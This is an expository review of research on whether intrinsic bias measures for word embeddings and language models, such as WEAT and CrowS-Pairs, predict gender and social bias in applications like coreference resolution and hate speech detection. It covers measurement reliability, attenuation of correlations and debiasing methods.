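The first column shows direct bias, a measure from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the other two show measures adapted from later work. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, is the least biased model in the first two columns and the most biased in the third. GPT-2 has by far the largest gender component, yet by the second measure it is less biased than word2vec. The measures also gave different results for where in BERT the gender bias lies. One rose until the second-to-last layer, another peaked near the beginning and the end, and a third was almost flat.

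Bommasani and colleagues called these inconsistencies dramatic, and warned that nobody can judge a debiasing method without reliable bias scores from before and after it is applied. Much of the conflict in the table probably comes from the shape of the vector space. The third measure never subtracts one group from the other, so if "doctor" has a cosine of 0.9 with both male and female words, it scores 0.9 even though it favours neither. In a model whose vectors all lie in a narrow cone, every cosine is high, so every word looks biased. The second measure uses the difference between the two cosines, which must be small when both are close to 1, so every word looks neutral. Both measures rely on an unstated assumption that the vectors are fairly spread out, which was reasonable for word2vec and GloVe but not for GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

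The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT were trained on the same text, but their bias followed different patterns from layer to layer, whichever measure was used. The training text alone therefore doesn't determine a model's bias, so a researcher can't infer that bias from the text or from a static embedding trained on it.

Bommasani and colleagues left open whether the static tables reliably represent the original models. An average over many sentences can show a word's general associations, but it hides associations that reverse from one kind of sentence to another. Sheng and colleagues' experiment found such a reversal in how GPT-2 treated men and women.

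## 2020 to 2021: the reasons for testing static embeddings first

By 2020 researchers knew that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 had learned social stereotypes, but these models' bias scores depended heavily on the method of measurement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues instead used word2vec and fastText to test whether bias scores predict bias in applications. Their practical reasons were that static embeddings had many software toolkits, were used in many real applications, and had a simple design that kept the experiments simple, whereas contextual models "would add significant complexity". They also argued that a negative result would probably hold for larger models. The practical reasons were good in 2020, but the argument about larger models is much weaker.

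### Widely used and cheap to train

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2020 survey which found that a third of all papers on bias in language processing dealt with word embeddings, more than twice as many as with any other topic. They also counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT. If WEAT scores did not predict harm in applications, much of this research was addressing the wrong problem.

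Looking up a static vector takes almost no computation, whereas running text through BERT's 109 million parameters takes about 29 billion arithmetic operations. In *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, Gupta and Jaggi (2021) wrote that static embeddings typically take tens of millions of times less computation to use, which matters on small devices and when answers are needed quickly. They also noted that industry, medicine and the social sciences still used static embeddings.

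Static embeddings take less computation than BERT and were often nearly as accurate. In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) trained the same kinds of classifier on BERT, GloVe and random vectors. With the full training data, GloVe came within ten points of BERT in 11 of 15 comparisons. It was 0.9 points behind at judging whether a phrase expresses a positive or negative opinion and 2.7 points behind at finding the names of people, places and organisations, but 40 points behind at judging whether sentences are grammatical. BERT's lead was usually larger on text with complex structure or ambiguous words. The comparison favoured GloVe somewhat, because the team kept BERT's weights fixed, and fine-tuning usually makes BERT more accurate. Arora and colleagues also report that static and even random vectors were competitive with BERT in production tasks at a large technology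 company, but those tasks are confidential.

Static embeddings were therefore realistic to test in 2020, but they are much less so now. Katô and Miyao, who repeated the experiment in 2024, described large language models as the mainstream and cautioned that their results on static embeddings do not apply directly to these models.

Katô and Miyao gave another reason for using static embeddings that has held up better. Measuring a correlation across models requires many models with different levels of bias, and static embeddings are small enough for one team to train in bulk. Training one word2vec embedding on Wikipedia took them about four hours on nine processors, and training one fastText embedding took about eight hours. According to Arora and colleagues, training the smaller standard version of BERT takes four days on 16 TPU chips, specialised processors for neural networks. At those rates,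 training 45 word2vec embeddings takes 180 hours, while training 45 BERT models takes 180 days. The experiment also requires a new application for every embedding, but training these takes little computation too. Katô and Miyao trained 216 coreference systems, each in about an hour and a quarter on a single graphics processor.

Researchers who can't afford to train contextual models can collect ready-made ones. Katô and Miyao mention an earlier study by Cao and coauthors that compared 19 pre-trained language models, none of them debiased. Researchers can't control how much the models in such a collection differ in bias. The models also differ in size, design and training text, any of which could affect both scores at once. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which applies ideas from psychological testing to bias scores, gives the example of a small model that may fail to process a prompt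 correctly and answer at random, and so show no bias. Among models of mixed ability, two bias scores could then rise together only because the more capable models' answers aren't random. Using forty-five embeddings made with one algorithm from versions of one text avoids most of this problem.

Training many language models has since become more feasible. *PolyPythias* (2025) measures gender bias across fifty pre-training runs. The runs differ in model size and random seed (the number that determines chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the text), but nobody deliberately varied their level of bias.

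### Why a correlation is easier to see in a simple system

Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose that every model has a true intrinsic bias and a true application bias, and that measuring them adds random error to each. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences between the models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

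A reliability of 1 means no error, and 0 means nothing but error. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the errors have nothing to do with the true values or with each other, they leave the covariance as it was but enlarge both standard deviations. The correlation therefore shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

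Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) give a modern derivation in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*.

Suppose the true correlation between intrinsic bias and application bias is 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.9, the expected measured correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.72. If the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.39. The true correlation is the same in both cases, but in the second a researcher would report a weak correlation or none.

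Whether the researcher reports a significant correlation depends on the number of models. By the usual standard, a two-sided test at the 5% level, a correlation is significant only if unrelated measures would produce one that strong in at most 5% of samples. The table gives the smallest significant correlation for three sample sizes, including the 19 models of Cao and coauthors and the 45 embeddings of Katô and Miyao. It also gives the approximate chance of finding a significant correlation in each of the example's two cases.

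| Number of models | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of passing if 0.72 is expected | Chance of passing if 0.39 is expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.71 | 55% | 15% |
| 19 | 0.46 | 95% | 40% |
| 45 | 0.29 | over 99% | 75% |

A researcher with eight models and noisy measures would miss this strong relation about six times out of seven, but one with 45 models and good measures would almost never miss it.

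Adding models does not undo the attenuation. Saccenti and colleagues point out that the expected correlation is itself lower, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the lower figure. In principle, one can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula, but this correction is unstable with noisy data, so it is better to start with reliable measures. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, a psychology paper, describes a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

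Using models that take little compute to train helps with reliability in two ways. First, the researcher can create models whose true bias scores differ more. Reliability depends on how much the true scores differ as well as on the size of the measurement error. If the error and the true scores both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability is only 0.5. If the researcher debiases some embeddings and overbiases others until the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability of the same measure rises to 0.9. Katô and Miyao therefore wanted embeddings at many levels of bias, not just many embeddings.

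The researcher can also train several models at each level and average their scores. If the errors are independent, averaging four runs raises a reliability of 0.4 to about 0.73 and one of 0.6 to about 0.86, and the expected correlation in the example rises from 0.39 to 0.63. Averaging also seems to work in large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) covers cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than social stereotypes. The scores varied with the random seed for fine-tuning, and some were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. But averages over three seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model.

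The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Saccenti and colleagues show that shared errors can distort a correlation in other ways, including by raising it. Errors could be shared here if, for example, the same few occupations appear in the WEAT word list and in the application's test sentences, because an unusual vector for one word could then shift both scores together.

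### How repeatable the scores are

Later studies suggest that bias scores are more repeatable for static embeddings than for contextual models, which would strengthen the case for testing static embeddings first. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained word2vec and GloVe on three bodies of text, 32 times for each combination, changing only the random seed. For most words, the reliability of the gender bias score was above 0.6. In word2vec embeddings of Wikipedia text, only one of 10,000 common words had a reliability below 0.5, though scores for rare words were less reliable.

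These figures describe the scores of single words, so they can't be used directly in the formula for a correlation across whole embeddings. A repeatable score also isn't necessarily correct. Du and colleagues compared three rules for calculating gender bias from the same vectors and found that the rules generally agreed poorly on the size of a word's bias.

BERT's bias scores are less stable. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained two sizes of BERT five times each, changing only the random seed. On some SEAT tests, the measured bias was stereotypical in one run and in the opposite direction in another. They also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so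 50% is neutral. For religion, the smaller BERT averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. Performance on ordinary tasks varied little between runs. Accuracy at sentiment analysis, for instance, had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the bias scores had changed.

Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measured how much more likely BERT was to put "he" than "she" before each of 923 job titles, and compared the scores across five training runs. The scores from any two runs correlated at roughly 0.60. Most studies of BERT have used only the version its developers released, because training another costs too much. Any bias these studies found towards a particular job may therefore be specific to that training run.

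Some of this variation may be real rather than measurement error. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* points out that a different seed could lead a model to learn a different degree of bias, in which case a good measure should give a different score. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) gives evidence of this from coreference systems built on several training runs of BERT. It scored their gender bias with Winogender, a test similar to WinoBias. To separate the effect of BERT's seed from chance in training the coreference systems, the researchers trained 25 more systems on each of several BERTs. One BERT still differed from another by 0.203 on a score that averaged 0.45 across runs, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.009).

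A real difference between training runs would not weaken a correlation across models. If a seed gives BERT a stronger stereotype and the application built on it picks up that stereotype, both scores rise, and the extra variation strengthens the correlation. Researchers therefore need repeated training runs to separate error from real variation before they interpret a weak correlation. Unstable scores alone don't prove that contextual models have low reliability in the formula's sense. With static embeddings, the variation is smaller, and repeated training takes little enough compute to be practical.

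### The argument from small models to large ones

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wanted their result to matter for contextual models too. If the correlation was missing in simple embeddings, they wrote, this was "unlikely to be changed by adding more architectural layers and configurable hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers. Set out in full, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

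1. In static embeddings, intrinsic bias scores do not reliably correlate with the bias of applications.
2. Larger models only add complications, which can weaken a correlation but not create one.
3. A reliable correlation is therefore unlikely in larger models.

If both premises are true, the argument is sensible, because static embeddings are then the most favourable case, and a relation that doesn't appear there probably won't appear in a harder one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had a little evidence for the second premise. In their experiments, fastText behaved less predictably than word2vec, perhaps because it builds words from pieces, and contextual models also use pieces of words. But this compares two static embeddings, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a whole pre-trained network replaces a table of word vectors.

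The first premise depends on a sound experiment, and attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by unreliable measurement, can hide a relation in static embeddings too. Du and colleagues suggested measuring the reliability of the application scores, since low reliability might explain part of the missing correlation. Katô and Miyao later objected that the two scores had in most cases measured different stereotypes. If the first premise is false, the argument supports no conclusion about larger models.

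Even if the first premise is sound, the appeal to complications is weaker than it seems. Complications add noise, which hides real correlations, so the noisier the larger models are, the weaker the evidence from a missing correlation. If the true correlation were 0.1 in static embeddings but 0.8 in contextual models, and the contextual measures had the low reliabilities of the earlier example, an experiment with eight contextual models would probably find no significant correlation. That is the result the argument would lead us to expect, even though the true correlation is strong.

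Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised engineers not to rely on WEAT as a substitute for testing the application. That advice holds whether the relation between WEAT scores and application bias is absent or only hidden by noise, since a score too noisy to correlate with application bias is also too noisy to predict it. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether removing stereotypes from a model would make its behaviour fairer, because the stereotypes might cause harm even if the score is too noisy to predict it.

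The more serious problem is that a larger model may be a different kind of model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the word vectors frozen and fed them to a separate network, which learned its task from labelled examples. In Katô and Miyao's version of the experiment, this network had about 1.8 million trainable parameters for coreference and about 360,000 for hate speech detection. The networks received only a list of numbers for each word from the embedding, so a gender stereotype in the embedding could affect the application only to the extent that the network learned to use it.

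A large contextual model has no such boundary between the embedding and the rest. Its upper layers learn from the same text as its word vectors, so they can absorb stereotypes too, and fine-tuning starts from those weights. When an employer prompts a large language model to choose between two applicants, the same network holds the association between names and jobs and makes the decision. There may be fewer steps between the stereotype and the outcome than with static embeddings, although the phrase "more architectural layers" suggests more.

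This difference could make the link between associations and behaviour stronger in large language models than in static embeddings. The link could also be weaker, because developers train large language models further to give acceptable answers, and that training might change what a model writes without changing its associations. Experiments on static embeddings can't show which happens, because a fixed table of word vectors makes no decisions and receives no such training.

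## 2021: whether bias scores of static embeddings predicted bias in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models to test whether embeddings with higher WEAT scores lead to applications with larger gaps between groups. They presented the results at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2021. WEAT scores and these gaps had a moderate positive correlation in a handful of settings, but no correlation or a negative one in most. The team concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method works.

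### The design

The experiment was a loop with four steps:

1. Train a word2vec or fastText embedding.
2. Compute its WEAT effect size.
3. Freeze the vectors, train an application on them, and measure the application's gaps in precision and recall between two groups.
4. Change the bias of the embedding and return to step 2.

Each pass gave one point on a scatterplot of WEAT score against the application's gap, and after enough passes the team calculated Pearson's correlation. Freezing the vectors matters because training an application can otherwise change them, and the WEAT score would then describe vectors that the finished application doesn't use.

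Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested three applications. The first was a neural coreference system, trained on a standard collection of annotated English text and tested on WinoBias. The second was a small neural network that detects hate speech in English tweets. To measure its bias, they labelled ten thousand test tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. The third was a Spanish hate speech detector, tested on comments directed at women and at migrants. The embeddings were trained on text that matched each application, with 440 million words of Wikipedia for coreference, 38 million words of English tweets for the English detector and 143 million words of Spanish tweets for the Spanish one.

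For English, the team used WEAT tests 6, 7 and 8, the gender tests on careers, mathematics and science. They replaced the first names in test 6 with words such as "man" and "she", because WinoBias contains no names. For Spanish, they used one test for gender and one for migrants. With two kinds of embedding and two kinds of gap, there were 32 combinations, each with its own scatterplot.

### Two ways of changing an embedding's bias

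Earlier studies had only tried to reduce bias, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also ran the debiasing methods in reverse to increase it, which gave them a wider range of bias scores. They chose one method that changes the training text and one that changes the finished vectors. A large company that trains its own embeddings can use either method, but a small company that downloads ready-made vectors can use only the second.

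Both methods need lists of stereotyped words. The team started from the WEAT lists, added the words' nearest neighbours in a ready-made embedding, and removed odd entries by hand, which left 200 to 400 words. With only the original WEAT words, the trends were similar but smaller.

Dataset balancing deletes sentences from the training text. To debias the embeddings, the program deletes some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper." To overbias them, it deletes some that go against one, such as "He was a talented housekeeper" or "She was a talented analyst." The team never removed more than 5% of the text, so that the embeddings would still be trained on nearly the same amount of data.

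Attract-Repel changes the vectors. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, designed it to correct a weakness of ordinary embeddings, which often place opposites such as "vacant" and "occupied" close together because they occur in similar sentences. The algorithm takes lists of synonyms and antonyms and works through them in small batches. For two synonyms with vectors $x_l$ and $x_r$, it finds the closest other vector in the batch to each of them, $t_l$ and $t_r$. The cost of the pair is

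$$\max(0,\ \delta + x_l \cdot t_l - x_l \cdot x_r) + \max(0,\ \delta + x_r \cdot t_r - x_l \cdot x_r)$$

and the algorithm moves the vectors to lower it. The cost reaches zero when the synonyms are more similar to each other than to their closest rivals by at least the margin $\delta$. For antonyms the rivals are the vectors furthest away and the signs are reversed, so the cost reaches zero when the antonyms are less similar to each other than to those rivals. A third term penalises each vector for moving away from its original position:

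$$\lambda \sum_i \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the original vector and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty preserves most of what the embedding had learned from its text.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the thesaurus with stereotypes. To debias, they listed "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms, and to overbias they swapped the lists. Suppose "she" has a dot product of 0.20 with "analyst" and 0.45 with the closest other word, and the margin is 0.10. The first part of the loss is then 0.10 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.35. The algorithm pulls "she" and "analyst" together until their dot product is 0.10 higher than the one between "she" and the other word, or until the penalty for moving them outweighs the gain. The team ran the algorithm for at most five rounds.

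The lists were derived from the WEAT words, so both methods act on almost the same associations that WEAT measures, and the WEAT score would be expected to change. It was unclear whether bias in the applications would change too.

### Why the experiment did not remove the gender direction

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues excluded the best-known way to debias an embedding, deleting its gender direction, because of a finding in *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019).

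Gonen and Goldberg tested the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased, using the clustering test that Basta and colleagues later used on ELMo. They sorted 1,000 supposedly neutral words into two clusters. Before debiasing, half of these words had leaned strongly towards "he" and half towards "she". After debiasing, the clusters still matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9%. Chance would give about 50%. The result was only a little better, at 85.6%, for a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

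Deleting one direction out of 300 leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it's still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg measured the correlation, across a list of professions, between each word's original bias and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours. Debiasing reduced this correlation only from 0.747 to 0.606. Using WEAT, they also still found significant stereotypes when they replaced words such as "he" and "she", which the debiasing method treats specially, with first names.

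Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore expected that removing the gender direction would lower the WEAT score without changing bias in the application. Including embeddings altered this way would have weakened the correlation for a reason that was already known. They plotted the vectors before and after applying their own two methods and confirmed that these methods do change the clusters.

The expectation about applications was at best half right, because two earlier studies had found large effects. In the study that introduced WinoBias, Zhao and colleagues isolated the embedding's contribution by training a neural coreference system on text with anonymised names, first with ordinary GloVe vectors and then with debiased ones. With the debiased vectors, the gap fell from 21.3 to 7.9 points of F1 on the WinoBias sentences that require understanding the situation, and from 16.1 to 0.9 on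 the easier ones.

In the other study, the gap grew after debiasing. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a network to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 short biographies, again with frozen GloVe vectors. They measured bias as the difference in recall between women and men, averaged over 28 occupations. The score was 0.091 with ordinary vectors and rose to 0.119 when they removed the gender direction from the neutral words.

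Prost and colleagues traced the increase to gendered words such as "she" and "Mr", which the method leaves unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, haphazard gender components obscure the clear signal from the gendered words. Removing those components makes the signal easier to detect. When the team removed the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and gave both words in each gendered pair the same vector, the score fell to 0.069 and accuracy hardly changed.

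Removing the gender direction does affect applications, but whether it helps depends on the task and on which words the method changes. The experiment by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues can't show how well WEAT would have predicted bias in applications with the method developers were most likely to know.

### Coreference: a correlation with word2vec only

The table gives the correlations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported between WEAT and each application's gap.

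| Application and bias | Precision gap | Recall gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive with word2vec, none with fastText | moderate positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | none | positive with Attract-Repel, negative with dataset balancing |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | moderate negative with fastText | none |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative with word2vec | positive with fastText and dataset balancing only |

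The results for coreference came closest to what debiasing researchers had assumed. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores for the embeddings correlated significantly with larger gaps in the systems' precision and recall on WinoBias. The team had expected the clearest relation here, because moving "she" closer to career words should help a system link "she" to a physician, and because they considered WinoBias as close a match to the WEAT tests as one could find. Katô and Miyao later disputed that match, since the WEAT lists contain words such as "salary" and "algebra", while WinoBias uses occupations.

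The experiment was also small enough to miss a real relation. Katô and Miyao write that their 45 embeddings gave them more than twice as many data points as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had, so the earlier study had at most 22. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study with 22 data points would find a significant correlation slightly less than half of the time. The lack of a correlation for fastText is therefore compatible with a modest relation between the two scores.

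### Do word pieces explain the fastText result?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attributed the difference between word2vec and fastText to word pieces. In fastText, the vector for "childish" includes pieces it shares with "child", as well as shorter fragments, such as "ch", that occur in many words. If dataset balancing removes some sentences about housekeepers, the vectors for the pieces of "housekeeper" change, and so do the vectors for every other word that contains those pieces, which makes the total effect hard to predict. The team predicted that the relation between bias scores and bias in applications might be even less clear in larger models that rely entirely on word pieces.

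The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It also explains the results for dataset balancing better than those for Attract-Repel, which edits each word's vector after fastText has added up the pieces. If shared pieces were the whole explanation, fastText should have behaved much like word2vec with Attract-Repel.

The team also cited *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) for the idea that fastText resists absorbing bias in the first place. Lauscher and Glavaš offered this as a hypothesis, and their figures for gender don't support it. They trained several kinds of embedding on English Wikipedia and ran WEAT on each. Their word2vec embedding used the method's other variant, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

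| WEAT test | word2vec | fastText | GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6: male / female names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 7: mathematics / arts, male and female | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 8: science / arts, male and female | 0.39 | 1.30 | 1.28 |

FastText scored at least as high as word2vec on all three gender tests. Neither showed a significant bias on the tests that pair European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, while GloVe's effect sizes on those tests were between 1.16 and 1.40. Word2vec doesn't use word pieces, so they can't explain its low scores there.

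Later evidence also counts against the explanation. When Katô and Miyao used the same occupations in WEAT and WinoBias, the two bias scores correlated as strongly for fastText as for word2vec. Word pieces may still matter in other ways. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that machine translation models tended to choose the gendered form of a profession's name that splits into fewer pieces, which is usually the male or stereotypical one. When both forms had the same number of pieces, the measured bias was mostly close to zero. But this effect comes from how many pieces a word has, not from pieces shared between words.

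### English hate speech: opposite trends for the two methods

For the English detector, the scatterplots showed no relation between WEAT and either gap. When the team separated the points by the method used to change the embeddings, the correlation between WEAT and the recall gap was moderately positive for Attract-Repel and moderately negative for dataset balancing. These two trends had cancelled out in the combined plot. Both appeared with word2vec and fastText, and were stronger with fastText.

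Significant trends in opposite directions are a more serious problem for WEAT than a missing correlation. Random noise probably would not produce them. A developer who knew only that an embedding's WEAT score had fallen could not tell whether the recall gap had grown or shrunk. The result suggests that each method affects the detector in its own way, and that the change in WEAT is a side effect.

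Even the positive trend doesn't show that debiasing helped. The gap is performance on tweets aimed at men minus performance on tweets aimed at women. Before any change to the embeddings, the recall gap was −6 points with both word2vec and fastText, because the detectors missed more of the abuse aimed at men. A positive correlation means that the gap falls as the WEAT score falls, which moves a negative gap further from zero. If the trend holds for the debiased embeddings, Attract-Repel lowered the WEAT score but made the detector's performance on the two groups less equal. However, recall gaps changed little across a wide range of WEAT scores.

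The two embeddings started with opposite biases in precision. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. False positives therefore made up a larger share of the tweets flagged as attacks on women with fastText, and of those flagged as attacks on men with word2vec. Both embeddings were trained on the same tweets and used in the same kind of detector, so the choice of embedding algorithm determined which group had the worse precision.

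One reason for the weak results may be that stereotypes about careers and school subjects have little to do with abuse. *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers took word2vec, fastText and GloVe, made two debiased versions of each, and trained detectors on the frozen vectors. They distinguished bias against people who write posts, which may lead a detector to flag harmless messages, from bias against the targets of hate, which may lead it to miss abuse.

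Sun and colleagues' embedding scores predicted bias against targets but not bias against authors. For women as targets, the predictive score measured how close words such as "she" lie to positive and negative words. Improvements in this score were associated with fewer missed attacks on women relative to men, whereas two scores based on stereotyped roles had no significant relation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only nine versions of the embeddings for each kind of bias and most of the individual effects of debiasing were not significant. Still, it indicates that the choice of association matters for predicting a particular harm.

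### Spanish and the problem of grammatical gender

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues included Spanish because it marks gender throughout its grammar. They tested only hate speech detection in Spanish, since a Spanish version of WinoBias would be too easy. The form of the noun already shows whether a physician is a man or a woman.

Lauscher and Glavaš had already created a Spanish WEAT by machine-translating the word lists into Spanish and five other languages and having native speakers correct the results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the Spanish lists too literal. "Amy" is a rare name in Spanish-speaking countries and has upper-class connotations that the original test did not intend. "Firearms" had become "arma de fuego", which is correct, but Spanish speakers normally say "armas", and a three-word phrase has no entry in an embedding table of single words.

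Grammatical gender caused a deeper problem. In Spanish, "ciencia" (science), "geometría" (geometry), "escultura" (sculpture) and "novela" (novel) are all feminine nouns, for reasons unrelated to women. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) showed that nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, because the articles and adjectives around them agree with them. Debiasing methods did not remove this effect, but neutralising the gender markings in the surrounding text before training did. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that the effect is larger than that of stereotypes.

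A shift towards "female" shared by all target words would cancel out in the WEAT score, so the distortion comes from any imbalance between the lists. If the mathematics list has a few more masculine nouns, such as "cálculo" (calculus), than the arts list, mathematics will look more male even in a text free of stereotypes.

The team therefore replaced most abstract nouns with the masculine and feminine forms of other words, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific) or "escritor" and "escritora" (writer). This balances grammatical gender, but it also changes what the test measures, because many of the new words describe people in a profession, whereas the English lists name fields of study.

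Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote a new test for bias against migrants, modelled on the WEAT tests for race. It uses pleasant and unpleasant words and two lists of first names, taken from a study of which Spanish first names people regard as upper or lower class. The researchers used class as a stand-in for migration because the two are closely related. The list of migrant names includes "Britney", "Brayan" and "Yeison", so the test may measure contempt for lower-class names as much as hostility to migrants.

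Neither Spanish test gave a reliable positive correlation. The gender test had a moderate negative correlation with the precision gap for fastText, and no positive correlation in any condition. The detectors recognised hate speech against women more easily than other hate speech, with an F1 in the high 80s, perhaps because the examples contained distinctive slurs. Hate speech against migrants was much harder to detect, with an F1 in the low 60s. The only positive correlation for migrants was in recall, with fastText and dataset balancing, and the team thought it was probably noise. With 32 combinations and further splits by method, a few such results would occur by chance.

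The Spanish part of the experiment was also the weakest, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge. It had fewer data points, and most clustered in the middle of the plot because the bias was difficult to change. A Spanish adjective has several forms where English has one, so a word list covers less of the text. The embedding used to find additional words was trained mainly on news and scientific articles, whose vocabulary is rare in tweets. The migrant test relied on first names, but Twitter users usually refer to each other by username. The narrow range of bias could have hidden a real relation.

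### Other metrics and other tasks

According to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, a developer could either search for a combination of word lists, embedding, application and debiasing method in which the intrinsic score predicts the application's bias, or build the application and measure its bias directly. They thought the direct approach might be no more work than the search. It requires test data with labels for the groups concerned, and few such data sets existed, so they released their labelled tweets.

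They tested the correlation only for WEAT, so the title of their paper, which refers to intrinsic bias metrics in general, is broader than their results. Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, repeated the advice against the most common metric but recommended a different intrinsic one. It measures how easily a classifier can extract information such as gender from a model's internal vectors, and it did predict bias in applications.

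The applications were also all classification tasks, in which a system chooses among fixed answers and the researcher counts errors for each group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that such tasks can show whether a system works worse for some people, but not whether it portrays them in demeaning ways, which is a particular risk when a model writes text. They leave open whether intrinsic scores would predict bias better in models that generate text, citing a 2020 study by Vig and coauthors in which the embedding layer of such models had a stronger effect on gender bias than any other layer.

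## 2020 to 2022: the same question asked of fine-tuned Transformers

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected intrinsic bias scores to predict application bias no better in larger models than in static embeddings. Five studies from 2020 to 2022 tested contextual models. As expected, scores taken before fine-tuning were mostly poor predictors of application bias. But one study found that bias mitigation could survive further training, and another found an intrinsic measure that closely tracked the bias of coreference systems.

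To fine-tune a model such as BERT, developers usually add a small classification layer on top and continue training the whole network on labelled examples of the task. This training changes the model's vectors, whereas the vectors in the experiment on static embeddings were frozen. A bias score from the pre-trained model can predict application bias only if the stereotypes remain after fine-tuning, or if the new data contain similar ones.

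### Nineteen models compared

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. They computed three intrinsic scores for each model: CEAT, the log-probability score of Kurita and colleagues, and a score from StereoSet. StereoSet contains pairs of sentences, such as one that calls an Iranian man a terrorist and one that calls him hardworking. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability.

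To measure application bias, the team fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, then measured how often these classifiers flagged harmless text that mentioned a particular group. In a text-generation test without fine-tuning, they had models continue sentence openings from Wikipedia, collected in a data set called BOLD, and used automatic classifiers to rate the results.

Each measure gives one score per group, and the researchers used the variance of those scores as the model's bias. A model that treats all groups alike has a variance of zero. If intrinsic bias and application bias increase together, the two variances should correlate positively across models. However, the variance does not show which group is treated worse, so a model that favoured men on one measure and women on the other could look consistent.

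| Application measure | Models | Gender, CEAT | Gender, log probability | Race, CEAT | Race, log probability | Religion, CEAT | Religion, log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comment detection | 19 | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech detection | 19 | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 12 | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
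| Sentiment of generated text | 12 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

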